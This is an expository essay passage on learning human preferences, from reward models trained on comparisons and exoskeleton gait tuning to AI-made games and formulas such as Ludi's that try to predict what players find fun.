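A good reward for a backflip is hard to write by hand. The formula would have to turn the positions and speeds of the robot's joints into a score at every moment, and it would have to reward turning over in the air without also rewarding a robot that topples backward and rolls. Christiano and colleagues said it was unclear how to do this, but it was possible. *Learning from Observations Using a Single Video Demonstration and Human Feedback* (2019) compared its own method with a handwritten backflip reward taken from their work, which gave a higher score the more flips the robot completed in a given time. A person still has to watch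 the robot to judge whether its flips are graceful.

Christiano and colleagues also tested the method on tasks that had a known score, which they hid from the system. On eight simulated robot tasks, training on 700 human comparisons usually worked almost as well as training on the score itself. In *Enduro*, a racing game, training on human comparisons worked better. A system that learns only from the score gets few rewards because it rarely overtakes a car by luck, but people favored any progress toward passing one. In *Q\*bert*, the system trained on human answers never learned to beat the first level, possibly because the short clips confused people. Two-second clips, which are long enough to recognize a backflip, may also be too short for judging a joke that needs a minute of preparation.

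### Comfort that only the wearer can judge

Only the person inside a walking machine can feel whether it is comfortable. Wandercraft built Atalante, an exoskeleton with 12 powered joints that move the wearer's legs, to help people with impaired mobility walk. In *Preference-Based Learning for Exoskeleton Gait Optimization*, Tucker, Novoseller and colleagues (2019) measured how much energy wearers burned, a common target for tuning assistive devices. Energy use did not indicate which gait wearers preferred, because the exoskeleton does the walking.

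They therefore asked the wearers, three able-bodied people who each took 20 walks with step lengths between 8 and 18 centimeters. After each walk, the wearer said whether it was better or worse than the one before, and could ask for longer or shorter steps. The software recorded such a request as a preference for the suggested step length. Comparing every pair of the 15 available step lengths would have taken 105 comparisons, but this procedure needed at most 19, plus the suggestions. Afterward, the wearers tried the step lengths that the model rated best, average and worst, without knowing which was which. All three wearers' rankings matched the model's, which would happen by chance once in 216 times.

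Tucker, Cheng and colleagues (2020), in *Human Preference-Based Learning for High-dimensional Optimization of Exoskeleton Walking Gaits*, then tuned six settings together: the length, duration, width and height of the steps, and two angles of the pelvis. If each setting has ten values, there are a million possible gaits, too many for the earlier algorithm to update after every walk. Their new algorithm, LineCoSpar, searches along one line at a time:

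1. It takes the gait it currently estimates to be most comfortable and draws a line through it in a random direction. Moving along the line might make the steps slightly longer and wider at once.
2. It estimates the comfort of the gaits on that line and of every gait with feedback so far, along with its uncertainty about each. It assumes that similar gaits feel similar, and it links comfort to choices through the same S-shaped curve as the Bradley-Terry model.
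3. It draws at random one set of comfort values that fits the answers so far, and the wearer walks with the gait that scores highest in that draw. Promising gaits come up often, but uncertain ones also get a chance.
4. The wearer compares the walk with the previous one and may suggest a change. The algorithm adds both answers to its data and starts again.

Six able-bodied volunteers who had never used an exoskeleton each did 30 trials in about an hour, after an hour of preparation. Without telling them, Tucker and colleagues then had each one compare the gait the algorithm had ranked highest with four random ones. The top-ranked gait won 20 of the 24 comparisons. Four volunteers preferred it every time, one preferred it three times, and one preferred it only once. The method worked for most of the group, though random gaits are a weak comparison. A more practical test would compare the top-ranked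 gait with one that an experienced operator had chosen.

The volunteers also preferred different ways of walking. The tallest ended up with the shortest steps, about 8 centimeters, while a much shorter volunteer's were nearly 18. Tucker and colleagues fitted a formula for stable walking to five people's choices and used it to predict the sixth person's, repeating this for each volunteer. It predicted 62.5 to 100 percent of the choices for five volunteers, but only 12.5 percent for the other. A formula based on keeping the body's weight over the feet predicted all of that person's choices. These percentages are rough because each person made so few comparisons, but using one formula for everyone would clearly have given at least one wearer nearly the opposite of what they wanted.

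All the volunteers could walk without an exoskeleton. Tucker and colleagues expect people with paraplegia to have different preferences, so even in this study the judges differed somewhat from the end users. *POLAR* (2022) reports that the group later mapped how comfort varies across gaits and used the same kind of learning to tune a powered prosthesis and a two-legged robot.

### One person's taste in music

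A wearer could find a comfortable gait in 30 trials because only six settings could change, but taste in music can't be reduced to such a short list. In *GPT-2 Preference Learning for Music Generation*, the writer Gwern describes an attempt between November 2019 and January 2020 to train GPT-2, an early language model, on one person's taste. A small version of the model had already learned to write folk tunes in a notation that uses letters for notes. Gwern compared pairs of its tunes, and OpenAI's published code used the comparisons to train a reward model and then the policy.

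The first obstacle was a rule in the code that gave a score of −1 to any text without a period near the beginning. The rule made sense for English prose, but tunes rarely contain periods, so every one scored −1 until Gwern removed the rule. Later, training repeatedly led the model to write the same few notes over and over, a case of over-optimization that the reward model was too weak to prevent.

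Gwern found the work exhausting, listening to about ten seconds of each tune and managing around 200 ratings in an hour before needing a break. Reading at the same time made it impossible to remember the first tune while listening to the second. After 23 rounds of training, Gwern had rated 7,429 pairs, counting ties twice, and listened for more than 40 hours. In a blind test, Gwern preferred the trained model's tunes to the original model's in 93 of 210 comparisons, or 44 percent. Chance alone could easily produce that share if the two models were equally good. The test therefore found no improvement, and its result makes a large one very unlikely.

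Gwern's main explanation is that there were too few ratings, since OpenAI had used up to 60,000 for some writing tasks. The choice of pairs may also have contributed. Two unrelated tunes differ in many ways, so it is hard to tell from a preference which difference mattered. Comparing two endings to the same opening would have narrowed the possibilities. Gwern had also let a program mark broken tunes as losers, and these automatic ratings outnumbered Gwern's own by more than two to one, so the reward model may have learned to detect broken notation instead of pleasant music. Gwern suggested these causes in hindsight and did not test them.

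The poetry went even worse. Gwern gave up after a few rounds because the poems took too long to judge and each one failed in its own way. GPT-2 was tiny by current standards, so the experiment doesn't show how much a modern model could learn from 7,000 comparisons, though a listener would get about as tired today.

### What human judgments cost

Researchers have recently tried to learn more from each minute of a person's feedback. *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gave ten people with experience of reinforcement learning 21 minutes with each of two interfaces. One showed two clips at a time, and the other let them compare groups of clips. The group interface led to about 61 percent higher average reward and produced the better policy in seven of ten sessions. *CRED* (2026) instead looks for more informative questions. Its 25 participants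 answered only six per task and found its questions easier to judge than those of the other methods. The researchers limited the study to three methods to avoid tiring people.

These two studies measured success against a reward that the researchers already knew. The group-comparison study told its participants to break ties between simulated robots by how high the center was. Such tests can show that an interface collects useful answers quickly, but not that it captures what someone enjoys. *Interactive Multi-Objective Probabilistic Preference Learning with Soft and Hard Bounds* (2025) came closer to real use. Online workers looked for a cover photo for an educational magazine, with no fixed number of questions, and gave feedback on images until they felt they had found the best one. However, paid workers may be satisfied sooner than an editor would be.

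Some people can't answer a lot of questions. *Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning* (2026) concerns assistive robots for people with paralysis. Comparing every possible pair of options would severely fatigue these users, since just 20 options make 190 pairs. Even methods that pick only the most informative pairs are too demanding for them, so in the study they describe what they want in ordinary language.

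To avoid collecting human judgments, researchers often simulate the person with a program that always prefers the behavior with the higher known score. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) warns that systems tested only this way may fail with real people, who are inconsistent and biased. When eight people rated a fixed set of clips, they often gave different ratings to clips with similar scores, which the simulated raters did not do. *Residual Reward Models* (2025) describes comparisons in which most of its five volunteers preferred the clip with the lower score because the higher-scoring one looked clumsy or indirect. The interface displayed the scores, so the volunteers could see which clip had done better. Both groups were small, but counting such choices as mistakes would discard judgments that a program can't supply.

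Real inconsistency is a separate problem. Christiano and colleagues suggest that some of their systems learned less from human answers than from simulated ones partly because contractors made errors and disagreed with one another. One person's preferences can also conflict. *Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning* gives the example of a user who prefers fast robots to slow ones and silent robots to talkative ones, but dislikes a fast, silent robot because it is startling. A reward model can learn this if it scores speed and talkativeness together. It can't represent a cycle, in which someone prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, because if A scores higher than B and B scores higher than C, A must also score higher than C.

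In 2017, labor was a minor expense. Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 comparisons took about five hours, or $36 at the US minimum wage, while the computing cost about $25. Language models need far more answers, often from people with special skills. Lambert estimates in *Preference Data* that a small contract with a data company costs about $500,000. The company typically delivers the answers in weekly batches over six weeks. Developers may throw away much of the early data while they work out the instructions with the company, and they hope to see the model improve by the fourth or fifth week.

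Feedback becomes less useful with delay because the model keeps changing. Lambert says that the most useful comparisons are between outputs of the current model or a closely related one, since different models write in different ways. Answers about last month's outputs may concern faults that have since disappeared and miss new ones. When Christiano and colleagues collected all their comparisons at the start of training, some of their systems for the table-tennis game *Pong* learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, and played endless rallies. The reward model had learned only part of the goal, and nobody was comparing new clips that would have shown what was missing.

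Asking new questions solves that problem, but the people answering them also change. Lambert writes that preferences drift during and after labeling, and that they depend on how the question is framed. The ratings of the virtual dog changed after only two rounds. If a developer pools answers from the first and last weeks of a project, the reward model may treat a rise in people's standards as a disagreement about quality. Having the same people judge a few old pairs again would help distinguish the two, though it would take more of their time. For a quality such as comfort, the developer may even need to follow the drift. Tucker and colleagues note that wearers' preferences may change over time, and their volunteers had spent only about an hour walking in the machine.

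## Finding what is fun by building and playing

A reward model learns from comparisons between things that already exist. The designer of a new kind of game has no such comparisons, and asking future players what they want helps only partly, because people often don't know what they will enjoy until they try it. So designers build a rough version, play it, change it and play it again. Search algorithms can automate parts of this process, and AI coding tools have greatly reduced the work in each round.

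### Preferences that form in use

*Fable 5.2 One-Shotted My Nephew's Dream Game* (Toumbourou, 2026) describes making a fighting game for a boy named Aiden, who supplied drawings of the heroes and 12 villains and a loose story outline. The first version, finished in June, worked but wasn't worth playing for more than a couple of minutes. A later version was much better, and when the family played it together, the best part turned out to be unlocking relatives and a puppy by beating bosses. Aiden had asked for this only as one item on a long list. After seeing how well it worked, they added aunts, uncles and grandparents.

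People discover some of what they want from a game only by playing it. In *Shattering the Technical Barrier* (2026), a hobbyist describes trying a version of a game and then telling the AI to make two characters "hold hands tighter, but drift faster when swimming apart". That instruction would be hard to write before feeling how the characters moved.

The way a question is asked can shape the answer, even when the options are simple. In *The Construction of Preference* (1995), the psychologist Paul Slovic reviewed experiments suggesting that people often construct a preference when asked for one, instead of recalling one they already had. In one experiment, on the floor of a Las Vegas casino, gamblers considered two bets. The first gave an 11 in 12 chance of winning 12 chips and a 1 in 12 chance of losing 24. The second gave a 2 in 12 chance of winning 79 chips and a 10 in 12 chance of losing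 5. Both are worth 9 chips on average. When the gamblers had to choose a bet, they split about evenly. When they had to name the lowest price at which they would sell each bet, they priced the second higher about 88 percent of the time. Even among those who had chosen the first bet, 87 percent asked more for the second.

Slovic's explanation is that people focus on the amounts of money when naming a price and on the odds when choosing. In a later study, such reversals fell from 41 percent to 24 percent when the prizes were things like movie passes and restaurant dinners, which are harder to match to a price. Two economists ran experiments to discredit the finding, but to their surprise the reversals persisted. A game developer who asks players "Which would you rather play?" and "What would you pay for each?" can therefore get opposite rankings even if every answer is sincere.

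People don't construct all their preferences this way. Slovic applies the idea to options that are important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar, and reports that economists eventually eliminated the reversals in markets with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. Simon et al. (2008) add that people change their preferences while making a decision. But most of this research concerns options that people had only read about. Someone who can't predict whether a game will be fun may be sure after an hour of playing it. Playing gives people the experience they were trying to imagine, and it may also change what they want next.

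### Why old ratings mislead about new designs

A model that learns from past ratings can be accurate about familiar designs and still fail on new ones. Suppose players have rated game levels lasting two, four and six minutes, and the average ratings are 2.8, 3.4 and 3.7 out of 5. Let n be the number of two-minute steps beyond the shortest level, so n is 0, 1 and 2 for these levels. The formula 4.0 − 1.2 × 0.5ⁿ fits all three ratings exactly, and so does 2.8 + 0.75n − 0.15n². For a 12-minute level, where n is 5, the first formula predicts a rating of about 4.0 and the second predicts 2.8. We can't tell from these ratings which prediction is right, because nobody has played a level that long.

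A reward model has the same problem, but with thousands of features instead of one. Training corrects its scores only for the designs that people compared. For a game unlike any of those, the score depends on whatever pattern the network happened to learn, and the model's confidence in that score may still be high.

When several models fit the same ratings, their disagreement gives a rough measure of how uncertain a prediction is. The two formulas put the 12-minute level at about 3.4 on average, give or take 0.6. Suppose the designer could instead build an eight-minute level, where n is 3. The formulas predict 3.85 and 3.7 for it, or about 3.8, give or take 0.1. Anyone who goes by the prediction alone will build the eight-minute level. An exploration bonus changes this by ranking designs by

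prediction + κ × uncertainty,

where κ sets how much the designer values learning something new. If κ is 1, the 12-minute level gets 3.4 + 0.6 = 4.0 and the eight-minute level gets 3.8 + 0.1 = 3.9, so players try the 12-minute level first. The order flips if κ is below 0.8. Suppose players then rate the long level 3.1 and the uncertainty falls to 0.2. Its score drops to 3.3, and the eight-minute level is next. If they had loved the long level instead, the designer would have learned something that no number of eight-minute levels could have shown.

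The bonus works only if the uncertainty is realistic, and models trained on the same ratings can all make the same wrong prediction. There are also endless strange designs to be uncertain about, most of them bad, and players would get tired of testing them.

### Breeding pictures

Interactive evolution uses a person's taste to guide a search directly. The software shows a screen of variations, the user picks the ones they like, and the software combines and randomly alters those to make the next screen, or generation. Lehman and Miikkulainen explain in *Boosting interactive evolution using human computation* that the idea is that people may be able to recognize a quality that nobody can define. The user doesn't need to know what they are looking for and can change their mind on every screen.

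But users get tired. *Picbreeder* (Secretan, Beato and colleagues, 2011) cites Hideyuki Takagi's 2001 survey of the field, which put a normal session at 10 to 20 generations. Good results may take longer than that. The user also conveys little information in a session. If the user picks one of 16 pictures in each generation, each choice conveys at most as much as four yes-or-no answers (log₂ 16 = 4), so 20 generations convey at most as much as 80.

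Picbreeder, a website that Secretan and colleagues built, got around this by letting users continue from one another's pictures. If ten people breed a picture for 15 generations each, starting where the last person stopped, the result is 150 generations old and nobody is exhausted. A small neural network draws each picture by converting the position of every point into a shade. The networks start simple, and the algorithm adds parts over the generations, so the pictures can become more complex.

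Earlier systems often pooled all users' votes to steer a single search. Secretan and colleagues warn that when tastes conflict, pooling can produce mediocre results that satisfy nobody. On Picbreeder, each user could take a picture in a different direction, and a picture had to interest only one person to survive. Users had published more than 7,000 pictures by 2011, and Stanley reports in *The Picbreeder Experiment* that by its seventh year the site had almost 10,000 pictures from over 1,000 users. However, Secretan and colleagues concede that the pictures were not as good as expert artists' work and that most of the site's nearly 90,000 visits came from people with little interest in breeding pictures.

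In their book *Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned* (2015), Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley argue that people reached the site's best pictures by not aiming at them. For example, someone trying to breed a picture of a car would be unlikely to start with an alien face, but Stanley bred a car from another user's picture of one after the alien's round eyes moved down and began to look like wheels.

Woolley and Stanley (2011) tested the idea in *On The Deleterious Effects Of A Priori Objectives On Evolution And Representation*. They took pictures that Picbreeder users had bred and tried to reproduce them by having the evolutionary algorithm favor whatever looked most like the target picture, instead of whatever a person liked. It failed. They point out that the algorithm itself can't be the cause, since it had already produced these pictures when people made the selections. Their explanation is that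 the early ancestors of a good picture may look nothing like it, so a search that rewards resemblance discards them.

The experiment is weaker evidence against setting goals in general than it seems. Picbreeder's users could publish anything that appealed to them, and the researchers picked the targets, such as a skull or a car, afterward. Reproducing an exact picture is much harder than finding some good picture, and a score based on resemblance is a crude guide for either. A fairer test would ask half the users to breed an animal, let the other half breed whatever they liked, and have strangers rate the results without knowing which group made them.

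More recent work suggests that the path a search takes also affects what it produces. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025) compared the network behind Picbreeder's best-known skull with one trained by a standard method to produce the same image. Both drew the skull, but the conventionally trained network was disorganized inside, with related parts of the image split up and unrelated parts tangled together. The Picbreeder network largely avoided this. A well-organized design should be easier to vary in sensible ways, which would help anyone who wanted to keep developing it, but the finding is about how networks represent pictures, not how much people enjoy them.

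### Searching for novelty

Picbreeder also inspired Lehman and Stanley to design a search with no target and no person in it. Novelty search rewards a candidate for being different from everything found so far. *NOVELEAT*, a paper that combines the method with a conventional goal, gives the usual formula:

ρ(x) = (1/k) × [dist(x, μ₁) + … + dist(x, μₖ)].

Here ρ is the novelty of candidate x, and μ₁ to μₖ are the k earlier candidates most similar to it. If k is 3 and the distances from x to these candidates are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, the novelty is 0.2. A candidate at distances of 0.8, 0.9 and 1.0 has a novelty of 0.9, so the search keeps it and makes variations of it.

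In their best-known experiment, Lehman and Stanley trained simulated robots to get through a maze with dead ends close to the exit. Rewarding robots for ending up near the exit led them into the dead ends, and only 3 of 40 attempts succeeded. Rewarding them for ending up somewhere new led to success in 39 of 40 attempts. But a maze has a limited number of places to go, while the number of possible games is practically unlimited. A program can also tell when a robot gets out of a maze, but novelty doesn't show that a game is fun. A game that swapped the controls every three seconds would be novel and infuriating. Someone also has to decide how to measure the difference between games. If the measure covers only colors and shapes, the search will produce many games that look different but play the same.

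Quality-diversity search combines novelty with a measure of quality. A common version, MAP-Elites, sorts candidates into a grid. For game levels, one axis might be length and the other the amount of fighting. The algorithm picks a level from the grid, alters it and works out which cell the new level belongs in. If that cell is empty or holds a worse level, the algorithm puts the new level there. The grid can keep both a short, peaceful level that players rate 3.2 and a long, violent one rated 4.1, because they belong in different cells. This suits a quality such as fun, since some players may prefer the peaceful level, and altering that level might lead to a better one.

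It is hard to get enough ratings from players. A 10 by 10 grid has 100 cells, so judging one level per cell takes 1,000 ratings if each level needs 10. The search may also try thousands of levels before it finds good ones. Developers therefore usually replace the players with a formula or a reward model, whose mistakes then affect which level is kept in each cell.

OMNI, which Jenny Zhang, Lehman, Stanley and Jeff Clune introduced in 2023, uses a language model to judge which tasks are worth trying. The AI agents trained in simulated worlds with a huge number of possible tasks. Many of the tasks on which an agent is improving are dull variations, such as collecting three pieces of wood after learning to collect two. OMNI therefore prompts the language model with the tasks the agent already does well and has it pick others that would be interesting. The agents practiced tasks that were both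 interesting and learnable, and they learned more than agents whose tasks were chosen by improvement alone.

A language model is trained on a great deal of writing about what people find interesting, so it can rule out endless trivial novelties without anyone having to review them. But OMNI measured success by what agents learned, not by whether people enjoyed the tasks. The model's judgments are also based on what people have already written, so they may be least reliable for ideas without precedent.

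### Making games with AI in 2026

Most people who make games with AI use a much simpler search. They play the game, tell the model what is wrong and play the next version. *AI GameStore*, published in February 2026, used this process to make 100 browser games based on popular titles from Apple's App Store and Steam. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the games, and the person playing and commenting on each one considered it good after an average of 4.7 rounds of about two minutes each.

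Afterward, 106 other people each played ten of the games for two minutes apiece and rated how fun they were. The average was 52.4 out of 100, which the researchers call moderately fun and which is reasonable for games they built to test AI models. The result shows that a playable game required little human time, even in February, but not how much the human comments helped, because nobody rated the versions from before those comments.

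Models got much better at finding what is fun during the year. *Battle Drones* (Willison, 2026) describes making a strategy game in the style of *Command & Conquer*. The first version, from July, wasn't any fun, and the second wasn't much better. For the third, in October, Willison switched to the newer Claude Opus 5.5 and asked for better graphics, new units and better balance. The game looked good but quickly became boring. Willison then told the model to "Make it a LOT more fun", and the model did. Because Opus 5.5 had also made the boring third version, the new model alone can't explain the improvement. The last prompt stated the goal and left the model to work out what was missing, instead of listing features.

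A week later, *The October inflection point for vibe game development* (Willison, 2026) described four AI-made games that were enjoyable to play. One, a spot-the-difference game with pairs of 3D trees, came from a single request and needed no changes. It seemed to Willison that GPT-6 Astra could build a game but was weaker at judging what makes one fun.

Kenta Cho, a designer who has made about 500 small games under the name ABA Games, changed his assessment over the same period. In February he predicted that game development would remain comparatively hard for AI agents for the foreseeable future. In March, *Godot Is Well-Suited for Game Development with AI Coding Agents* (ABA Games, 2026) described a copy of *Flappy Bird* in which the bird visibly hit a pipe and flew through it. Telling the agent about the fault didn't help, but showing it a screenshot with the collision areas drawn in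 did. Some collision faults remained even when every automated test passed, so Cho still considered human playtesting important. By November, *Seven Tricks for Making Better Action Games with Claude Opus 5.5* (abagames) reported that the model handled nearly every part of development well. A person could make a game by describing it and then objecting to the parts they didn't like, though a few additions to the process noticeably improved game feel, meaning how satisfying the controls and movement are.

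Enthusiasts are more likely to publish their successes than their failures, but some write about their failures. *Post-mortem of my failed attempt to vibe-code a metroidvania game* concludes that its developer would have done better to spend the time learning the technical skills. A metroidvania is a large exploration game in which new abilities open up old areas, so its parts depend on one another far more than those of a spot-the-difference puzzle.

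Masahiro Sakurai, who created the *Super Smash Bros.* and *Kirby* series, has a different objection. In an interview reported by Landymore (2026) in *Creator of Super Smash Brothers Offers Blistering Takedown of AI-Generated Games*, he predicted that developers would use AI to "churn out" games for Steam, which already receives an estimated 19,000 new titles a year. He expects most of these AI-made games to consist of systems taken directly from existing games, and says AI is exceptionally good at this kind of imitation.

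The successful examples largely support him. Willison's strategy game imitates one from 1995, and Toumbourou asked for a game like *Teenage Mutant Ninja Turtles* and *Streets of Rage*. Designers and players spent decades finding out what works in these genres, and a model can reuse their discoveries. The games are no less fun as a result, but they are weak evidence about what a model can do without such discoveries to draw on. Willison agrees that the new challenge is to come up with novel and delightful concepts.

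### Is play indispensable?

Willison's tree game and Toumbourou's fighting game show that it is possible to make a fun game without first having people play it. Toumbourou gave Claude Fable 5.2 a long request before going to bed and in the morning found a game that was "a lot of fun". The model had written a bot that ran through all 12 stages and had checked screenshots for problems, but no person had played the new version. An older example is Yavalath, a board game that a program invented and selected using automatic measures.

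Play still improved Toumbourou's game. Aiden's brother Owen complained that his character lacked a smashing move, and Aiden insisted on having the most powerful weapon. No model could have predicted these requests from the drawings. But Owen and Aiden were asking for changes to a game starring them, and a game for strangers might benefit less from such changes.

Playtesting might be unnecessary if a model could improve games as well by itself as it does with players' comments. The experiment by Zhou and colleagues is some evidence against this, since players' feedback raised ratings while checklist reports lowered them, but a checklist of functions is a weak comparison. Willison's experience suggests comparing players' feedback with a simple instruction to make the game more fun. Both versions would get the same number of revisions, and new players would rate the results without knowing how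 each game was made. If the versions made without feedback did equally well, that would be strong evidence that playtests aren't needed, at least for games of that kind. The evidence would be just as strong if the feedback came from an AI system's playtest notes instead of from people.

In the hardest test, a model would predict which of two unfamiliar games people would enjoy more before anyone had played either, and then people would play both. About 50 pairs with clear winners would be enough to distinguish a model that is right 70 percent of the time from one that is guessing. The games would need new rules, not just new pictures, or the model could succeed by recognizing the genre. To replace a playtest, the model would also have to predict the winners about as well as one small group of players predicts the choices of another. If a model passed repeatedly, designers could reasonably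 trust it with the next unfamiliar game and skip some playtests. They would still need occasional playtests to check the model, because players' tastes change.

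## Formulas that stand in for fun

A program may search through thousands of possible games, too many for people to play, so researchers have written formulas that score a game from its rules or from how artificial players play it. A score's usefulness depends on its connection with fun. Players' own reports measure fun, if imperfectly, while other things cause it, as learning may, or only accompany it. For example, people often play a good game late into the night, but a developer could also lengthen sessions by removing the save button, which wouldn't make the game more fun. Increasing a cause of fun should produce more fun, at least up to a point, but increasing something that only accompanies fun may have no effect or do harm.

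### Fun as learning

The best-known theory comes from Raph Koster, a designer of online games. Engadget's *GDC Online 2012* (2012) reports that Koster first presented it after working on *Star Wars Galaxies*, a game that some critics had said wasn't fun enough. In the theory, games teach patterns, and fun is the brain's reward for learning them. A small child can enjoy tic-tac-toe, but the game becomes dull once a player works out how to force a draw. In *Theory of Fun 10 Years Later*, a talk from 2012, Koster said, "With games, learning is the drug." His *Game design is simple, actually* sums up fun as "basically about making progress on prediction".

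Koster means something narrower by "fun" than most players do. A burst of confetti on the screen is a delight, which Koster considers brief and separate from fun. Comfort and story are good reasons to play a game, but they aren't fun in this sense either. Some people call Koster's version "kfun" to avoid confusion. Players who rate a game's fun may also count the confetti, the comfort and the story, so even a perfect measure of learning would miss part of what they are rating.

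The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber had been working on a mathematical version of a similar idea since 1990. Schmidhuber (2008), in *Driven by Compression Progress*, argues that data becomes interesting to an observer while the observer is learning to predict or compress it better. Let L(t) be the number of bits the observer needs to describe the data at time t. In its simplest form, the interest at that moment is

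L(t − 1) − L(t).

Schmidhuber treats compressibility as a kind of subjective beauty, and interest as the rate at which it improves. Suppose a listener needs 1,000 bits to describe a song at first, and 600 after noticing that the chorus repeats. The 400 bits saved measure how interesting that discovery was. If the next hearing saves only 10 more, the song is becoming boring, though it can still be beautiful because it remains compressible. Television static always takes the full 1,000 bits to describe, so it is never interesting, even though every moment of it is unpredictable.

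### Evolving games that a network can learn

Nobody can count the bits of information in a player's head, so *An Experiment in Automatic Game Design* (Togelius and Schmidhuber, 2008) used a small neural network as the learner instead. *Automatic Game Design* (Togelius, 2008) explains the method for a general audience. The player moves one square at a time on a grid with a few walls and red, green and blue things. The rules set how many things of each color there are, how they move, what happens in a collision, and what score the player must reach before time runs out. If touching red things earns points and touching green ones is fatal, the result is a simple *Pac-Man*. A program can store each set of rules as a list of numbers and change the numbers at random to make new games.

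The program scores each game in two stages. It first plays by making random moves, and if it can win that way, the game gets a negative score. Otherwise, an evolutionary algorithm trains a neural network to play the game, and the score is the best result the network reaches after a fixed amount of training. On this view, a good game is one that a novice can't win at first but can gradually learn to win.

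The experiment produced a couple of games, but Togelius found none of them very interesting. No human players rated them. When a reader suggested comparing people's ratings with the computed scores, Togelius agreed but said this would take a lot of data, and therefore games that people wanted to play. *The evolution of fun* (Sorenson and Pasquier, 2010) likewise left open whether people enjoy games that suit machine learning.

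Koster was delighted by the experiment but noticed a fault in the formula. In *Researchers work on procedural fun*, Koster wrote that the highest-scoring games were the easiest to win, whereas the fun ones would lie somewhere between easy and impossible. This happens because the formula uses the network's final performance, not its improvement. A game that the network masters in the first minute of training scores as well as one it masters slowly, as long as random play can't win either game. According to the theory, the first game would soon become boring. The formula therefore measures whether a game can be learned, not the process of learning that supposedly makes it fun.

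### What players' votes show about learning

Nobody tested the theory on a large scale with people until much later. In *Leveling up fun*, Brändle, Wu and Schulz examined about 1.8 million votes on levels that players had made for three games. If learning is what makes a game fun, people should prefer levels of medium difficulty, since they can learn little from trivial or hopeless ones.

In *Robozzle*, a puzzle game about writing small programs, players preferred levels of medium difficulty. But the players also supplied the difficulty ratings, and they may have called a level medium because they enjoyed it. The racing game *Trackmania* avoids this problem because track creators choose the difficulty category. Medium tracks again did best, but enjoyment was measured by the number of awards a track received, which presumably also depends on how many people tried it.

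The best data came from *Super Mario Maker*, in which players jump across gaps and avoid enemies. Brändle and colleagues calculated difficulty from the share of players who failed to finish each of 115,032 levels, and enjoyment from the share who gave it a star. Medium levels were popular, but so were very easy ones. Players also preferred levels about as hard as the creator's label had led them to expect. This contradicts theories that people have the most fun when they do better than expected, which predict that players should most enjoy levels that are easier than their labels.

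In the first of two small experiments on learning, 98 people guessed which number a machine would produce next and could switch machines at any time after three guesses. The machines varied in how widely their numbers were scattered. People stayed longest with machines whose numbers had a variance of 1, although a simulated learner with standard settings kept learning longest at variances of 10 or 100. Brändle and colleagues show that this peak shifts to lower variances if the simulated learner expects less scatter, so the result can be made to fit the theory but doesn't confirm it precisely. In the second experiment, 44 people uncovered numbers on a grid. They stayed longer when the numbers were high, even though the points were worth nothing and weren't added to a total.

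Brändle and colleagues describe an earlier study that gives better evidence that learning is a cause of enjoyment. The researchers had a game adjust its difficulty to suppress learning, and they found no relationship between players' enjoyment and how well the difficulty matched their skill. If people liked medium difficulty for its own sake, the match should still have affected their enjoyment.

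Fun has other possible explanations besides learning. Breitsohl and Deterding studied "juicy" feedback, the flashes and sounds with which a game responds to a player's actions, in an online experiment with 1,699 people. They measured competence, curiosity and effectance (the sense of having an effect on things). Curiosity predicted enjoyment most strongly, and only curiosity predicted how long people chose to keep playing. This result fits easily with Schmidhuber's theory, which is about curiosity, but less well with a formula that counts only improving skill.

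### Ludi and Yavalath

Cameron Browne started from people's preferences instead of a theory. Browne's program Ludi, which invented its games in 2007, writes rules for board games, plays the games against itself and measures how the play went. Nathan (2018), in *Cameron Browne's "Automatic generation and evaluation of recombination games"*, describes how Browne chose the measures. People played pairs of games drawn from 79 existing ones and said which game in each pair they preferred. Ludi played the same 79 games against itself and recorded 57 measurements of each. Browne kept the measurements that best tracked people's preferences and used them to score new games.

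Ludi then bred the games to make new ones. It stores each game's rules as a tree, with branches for things like the board and the winning condition, and it swaps or alters these branches. This produced 1,389 valid games, according to slides by Browne. A filter for serious flaws removed all but 19 of them, and Ludi scored the ones that remained.

One of the 19 was Yavalath, in which two players take turns placing stones on a board of hexagons. A player who gets four in a row wins, but a player who gets three in a row first loses. The second rule lets a player force an opponent's move. Suppose White has stones on the first, second and fourth cells of a line and threatens to fill the third. Black has to put a stone there, and if that stone completes three black stones in a row, Black loses.

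*Evolutionary Game Design*, Browne's 2012 entry for a prize in evolutionary computing, reports that new players understand the basic idea at once. They soon discover that they can force the opponent to block, and then that a forced block can make the opponent lose. Browne had not programmed Ludi to look for such discoveries, but they fit Koster's theory well.

People liked Yavalath. A Spanish company, nestorgames, published it in 2009, and by 2012 it ranked 99th among more than 4,300 abstract games on BoardGameGeek, a website where enthusiasts rate games. The designer Dieter Stein had worked on a similar idea but never found rules that made it work. Ludi's other published game, Ndengrod, came first in both Ludi's ranking and the human testers'. Its publisher moved it to Yavalath's hexagonal board so the two games could share a set, but players later found that it worked better on Ludi's original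 board.

This is the strongest case for replacing players with a formula, because Ludi's scores held up on games that did not exist when Browne chose the measurements. With 57 measurements tested on 79 games, some will match people's preferences by luck. Even if none were related to preference, about three would pass the usual 5 percent test. A formula built on chance matches would fail on new games, but the slides report a good correlation between Ludi's scores and players' rankings. Players ranked Yavalath second, and Ludi ranked it fourth. In SIGEVO's *Computer designed board game wins 2012 Humies*, Browne says the project's biggest surprise was Ludi's ability to predict what people would enjoy.

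Still, the test covered only 19 games from one family. Some of Ludi's measurements describe the kind of game, such as whether the aim is to get several pieces in a row, so the formula may partly reflect the testers' taste for certain kinds of game. Sorenson and Pasquier doubted that such a complicated formula would carry over to other settings. Some BoardGameGeek voters may also have liked the idea of a game invented by a computer, which nestorgames used in its marketing.

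Browne chose the measurements because they correlated with people's preferences, which doesn't show that they cause those preferences. This matters less than usual for Ludi because it searched only 1,389 games and people tested the survivors. A program that bred millions of games to raise the same score would have far more chances to find one that scored well without being fun.

The filter removed about 98 percent of the games. Browne quotes the researcher Barney Pell, who remarked in 1992 that a program able to declare a game uninteresting would show a true sign of intelligence. Ludi's success depended at least as much on recognizing bad games as on ranking the good ones, and a formula that recognizes bad games may need to capture much less of what makes a game fun than one that ranks good games.

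### Predicting what Super Mario players report

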